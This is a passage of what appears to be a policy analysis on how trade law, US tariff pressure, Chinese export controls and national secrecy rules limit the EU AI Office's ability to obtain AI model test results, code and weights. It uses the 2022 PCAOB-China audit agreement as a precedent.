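A developer that is willing to share its test results may be unable to, because its own government can classify them or require a licence to send them abroad. That government can also threaten the importing country with tariffs for requesting the results. Trade agreements further limit what the importing country may demand, though they leave more room to demand safety evidence than source code.

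### WTO rules for goods and services

The WTO complaints about REACH concerned chemicals, so they came under the agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers goods. An AI model built into a robot would fall under the same agreement. A model that runs on a server in Singapore and is used over the internet by people in Madrid is more likely a service, which comes under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). WTO members have never agreed whether a downloaded file is a good or a service, so it is unclear which agreement covers open weights.

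| | Technical barriers agreement | GATS |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of foreign and domestic suppliers | Always required | Required in sectors where the government has promised it |
| Necessity | A rule may not restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires | Matters mainly when a government relies on an exception |
| Accepted aims | An open list that includes health, safety and national security | A fixed list that includes public order, human health and compliance with safety laws |

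The EU's AI Act mostly treats foreign and domestic developers equally, since Mistral in Paris has the same duties to test its models as OpenAI. Only developers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, but GATS allows different treatment that does not put foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage, and a representative costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

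To argue that the EU's rule fails the necessity test, a complaining government would look for a less restrictive rule that worked equally well. It might argue that the EU should accept reports written for California. The EU could reply that California's law does not require a full set of evaluation results. The EU's rule would also be easier to defend than a ban on unapproved models, because a developer can launch a model without waiting for officials to approve its Model Report.

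If the EU needed an exception to trade rules, the one for human health would easily cover tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. It would cover tests for manipulation less well, and the EU might have to argue that those tests protect public order.

The best-known case on these exceptions began when Antigua challenged American laws against online gambling. In 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, but still faulted them because the United States had not shown that they applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. The EU would take a similar risk if it demanded test results from OpenAI but not from Mistral.

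A legal defeat might not matter much in practice. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing government can stall a case by appealing.

### Clauses on source code

Many recent trade agreements bar governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over source code, the instructions their programmers wrote, as a condition of selling software. Companies wanted these clauses because they feared officials would pass the code to local competitors.

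The EU's trade agreement with Britain limits when regulators can demand source code, and this influenced the drafting of the AI Act. *Digital Trade Rulez*, an article in the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, describes how the Commission's trade officials asked in 2021 for narrower source-code provisions in the Act to match the agreement. The agreement still lets a regulator demand code under certain conditions, notably to enforce a law that protects public safety. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has an exception for specific investigations and inspections.

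These exceptions cover requests made during an investigation better than routine filing requirements. If the AI Office suspected that the Singaporean company's safety filter did not work, it could probably justify asking for the filter's code. A law that made every developer file its code before launch would be much harder to justify. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) raises a similar difficulty for Britain, which may want private auditors to examine AI systems before they go on sale. The digital rights network EDRi (2025) lists the clauses as a barrier to oversight, even though their exceptions allow access in theory.

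Test results should fall outside the clauses because neither a table of scores nor a sample of a model's test output contains source code. The software that runs an evaluation does contain source code, but the clauses do not stop a developer from sharing it voluntarily.

Weights are a harder case. They are set during training, so on an ordinary reading they are not instructions that a programmer wrote. A developer could reply that weights do the same job in an AI model as code does in other software. Some agreements also protect algorithms, which would strengthen that argument. The Blavatnik School brief finds it unclear how far the clauses extend to parts of an AI system such as training data and algorithms.

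A developer can benefit from such a clause only if its own government has signed an agreement that contains one. The EU has no such agreement with the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based. It has negotiated one with Singapore, and Canada and Mexico have one with the United States.

Governments also discussed a source-code clause for a WTO agreement on electronic commerce. *How can accountability of AI and a high level of consumer protection*, a study for the German consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, warned that mandatory checks of high-risk AI before sale could breach such a clause unless they fitted the GATS exceptions. TACD, a forum of European and American consumer groups, added that governments would find these exceptions cumbersome to use because there were no international AI standards to cite. The negotiators left the clause out of the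 text they published in July 2024.

These clauses are a minor obstacle for a regulator that mainly wants evaluation results, but they would matter more if it wanted to examine a model's internals.

### American pressure on EU digital rules

The United States has a faster way to object to a European rule than a WTO complaint. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

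In an August 2025 joint statement, the EU and the United States promised to address unjustified digital trade barriers. The EU confirmed that it would not charge online companies for using European networks, but it did not agree to repeal its digital laws. The two sides continued to disagree about which barriers were unjustified.

The dispute escalated in the summer of 2026. In June, President Donald Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 21 July, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted a Section 301 investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.

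Trump announced an investigation the next day. Superville and Binkley (2026) report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* that he predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the EU's penalties against American companies would be reversed. The complaint was mainly about fines on large technology companies, not safety reports on AI models. But Google is also a frontier AI developer, and a fine under the AI Act could easily provoke the same reaction.

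A US tariff can cost Europe far more than a fine would bring in. Suppose the EU sells €500 billion of goods a year to the United States. If trade did not change, an extra tariff of one percentage point would raise €5 billion a year, about four times the €1.2 billion maximum fine in the earlier example. Part of that cost would fall on European exporters, most of which have nothing to do with AI. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) quotes Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist, as saying that Section 301 retaliation often falls on industries outside the original dispute.

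The EU has kept most of its rules so far. It fined Google almost a year after the joint statement. The Commission also began enforcing the AI Act on schedule, nine days after Trump's announcement.

American pressure may have contributed to the delay of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, but European companies had lobbied for it too. The delay also did not cover the general-purpose models that American frontier developers sell. American pressure will be harder to resist if the Commission wants to fine one of those developers or restrict its models.

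### China's draft export controls

China's government could prevent a developer from handing over some evidence. On 16 October 2026, it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 bans and 26 restrictions.

China's export bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for uses such as defence. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

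The draft treats the transfer of technology differently from access to a service, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains. It covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but leaves out access through programming interfaces, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. This distinction would affect each kind of evidence differently:

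- The AI Office could probably test Kimi K3 through a programming interface without a Chinese export licence.
- A list of test scores would probably not count as restricted technology either.
- A detailed account of how the developer trained the model might count.
- A copy of unpublished weights very likely would.

If a developer needed a licence to run its model on European servers, it might keep the model in China, where European officials could not inspect it without permission. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt from the controls, so they should not stop a developer from answering questions about weights it has published.

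China's draft export controls on AI technology aim, among other things, to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to the country's commerce ministry. A European regulator would share both aims. The draft is not a general ban on exports, and Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics noted that export control usually does not mean prohibition, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). But some exporters have had to register transfers in advance since the day of the announcement. The comment period ended on 15 November, and the final list may differ from the draft.

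### Secret test results

Governments have a better reason for secrecy when a test concerns weapons. Under American law, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret even if a private company produced it. If a model gave correct design details during a test, the developer might commit a crime by sending the transcript to Brussels. Records of a successful cyberattack could also be sensitive, especially if they revealed an unrepaired weakness.

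The Code of Practice lets developers redact a Model Report where national security law requires it. The AI Office would then have to trust the developer or its government that the redaction was justified. It could still ask for the number of attempts, the grading method and the safeguards, which would often be enough to judge whether the testers had worked carefully. A government could abuse the exception by classifying far more than necessary. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the EU cannot use it to ask about a system built only for the Pentagon.

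### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The United States has already made China open Chinese companies' audit papers by threatening the companies' access to American stock markets. Audit papers record how accountants checked a company's figures. An American body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the accountants of companies whose shares trade in the United States. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China obstructed its inspections for over a decade, citing national security.

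In 2020, after a Chinese coffee chain defrauded investors of more than $300 million, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required American regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's accountants for three years in a row because of a foreign government's position. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

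The PCAOB ruled in 2021 that China was blocking its work. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) reports that the decision affected 15 accounting firms and more than 160 of their clients, which were together worth about $1.5 trillion. The first trading bans could have come in 2024.

China signed an agreement with the PCAOB in August 2022. According to the PCAOB's *CHINA AGREEMENT* (2022), the American inspectors would choose which firms and audits to examine without Chinese input, see complete audit papers, and interview anyone involved. The governments did not publish the text, and they described it differently. According to Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S*, China stressed that the papers would pass through its own regulators, who would also take part in interviews. Some restricted data would be "view only" for inspectors.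 The law firm also warned that companies might keep their most sensitive information from their accountants, which would keep it from inspectors too.

The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting it. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks and inspected eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. It chose types of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. The PCAOB (2022) reported that it had received everything it asked for, without redactions, and it withdrew its ruling against China in December.

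In 2023, the PCAOB announced that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. In each of these, the accountants had not gathered enough evidence to support their work. The companies' accounts could still have been accurate, and PwC replied that inspectors had not found any of its audit opinions to be incorrect, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB uncovers problems in first China and Hong Kong inspections*. The PCAOB had found similar problems in its first inspections elsewhere. But nobody outside China could have known how weak the work was without seeing the audit papers.

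### Why China gave way

The Christian Science Monitor's *Back in business* attributes China's concession to a weak economy and the value of American investors' money to Chinese companies. The threat began to hurt those companies well before any ban. When American regulators named the first 11 companies in early 2022, investors sold Chinese shares heavily, according to Li (2022), in *Beijing Moves To Avoid Delisting of Chinese Companies in the U.S.* That April, China proposed dropping a rule that inspections should be done mainly by Chinese officials.

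China also reduced what it had to reveal. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life Insurance, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange (Orrick, *The U.S. and China Reach Agreement on Audit Cooperation*, 2022). An analyst quoted in BioCentury's *Signs of a breakthrough in China audit deal* (2022) thought their departure would ease Beijing's fear that inspectors would pick companies too sensitive to inspect. China's securities regulator could then say that audit papers generally contain no state secrets (CFO Brew, *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits*, 2022).

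The agreement has lasted, although American officials still have doubts about it. In February 2026, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission said that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming it (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October, the PCAOB's chairman watched an inspection in Shanghai (Caixin, 2026, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*), a visit that China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes as part of an effort to sustain the agreement.

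### How far the audit case applies to AI

The American law worked by penalizing companies for their government's refusal. The EU could write a similar rule for AI. If a government stopped its developers from supplying required evidence, the Commission could restrict all of that country's most capable models after a fixed period. The period would have to be much shorter than two years, because a developer can replace its leading model several times in two years.

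Such a rule would probably put less pressure on China than the audit law did. Chinese companies needed American investors, but a Chinese developer that gives its weights away may earn little in Europe. Some developers would leave the European market, as the five state-owned companies left American stock exchanges. The developers that left might be the ones whose models the AI Office most wanted to examine.

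A European threat to block the leading American models would be hard to believe, because European businesses would suffer immediately and might face new tariffs. The United States was in a stronger position with China, since it could manage without Chinese shares more easily than Chinese companies could manage without American capital. The PCAOB was also asking China for something that every other government with companies on American exchanges already accepted, whereas few governments have agreed to let foreign officials examine AI models.

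The inspection methods are easier to copy than the threat behind them. Officials could examine sensitive transcripts in a secure room in the developer's country and take away only their conclusions, as American inspectors did with restricted data in Hong Kong. The AI Office could also follow the PCAOB's example and test any promise of access by first requesting the files that a government had refused to release. But some AI tests may reveal how to build a weapon, which audit papers rarely do, so a government would have stronger grounds to refuse access to them.

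Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and anyone else who helps apply the law to protect confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. These rules reduce the harm a developer can expect from disclosure. In the earlier example, that expected harm affected the developer's decision more than the cost of the tests did. The rules offer less reassurance for unreleased weights, because one successful theft from the AI Office could cost a developer more than any fine.

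Article 78 also protects national security interests and classified information, but it does not settle what a developer should do when its own government forbids an answer the Commission demands. A company that withheld the answer to obey its own country's secrecy law would be doing so intentionally, so the Commission could fine it, and the company could only hope for leniency. An agreement between the two governments, like the one on audit papers, would protect the developer better than leaving it to choose which law to break.
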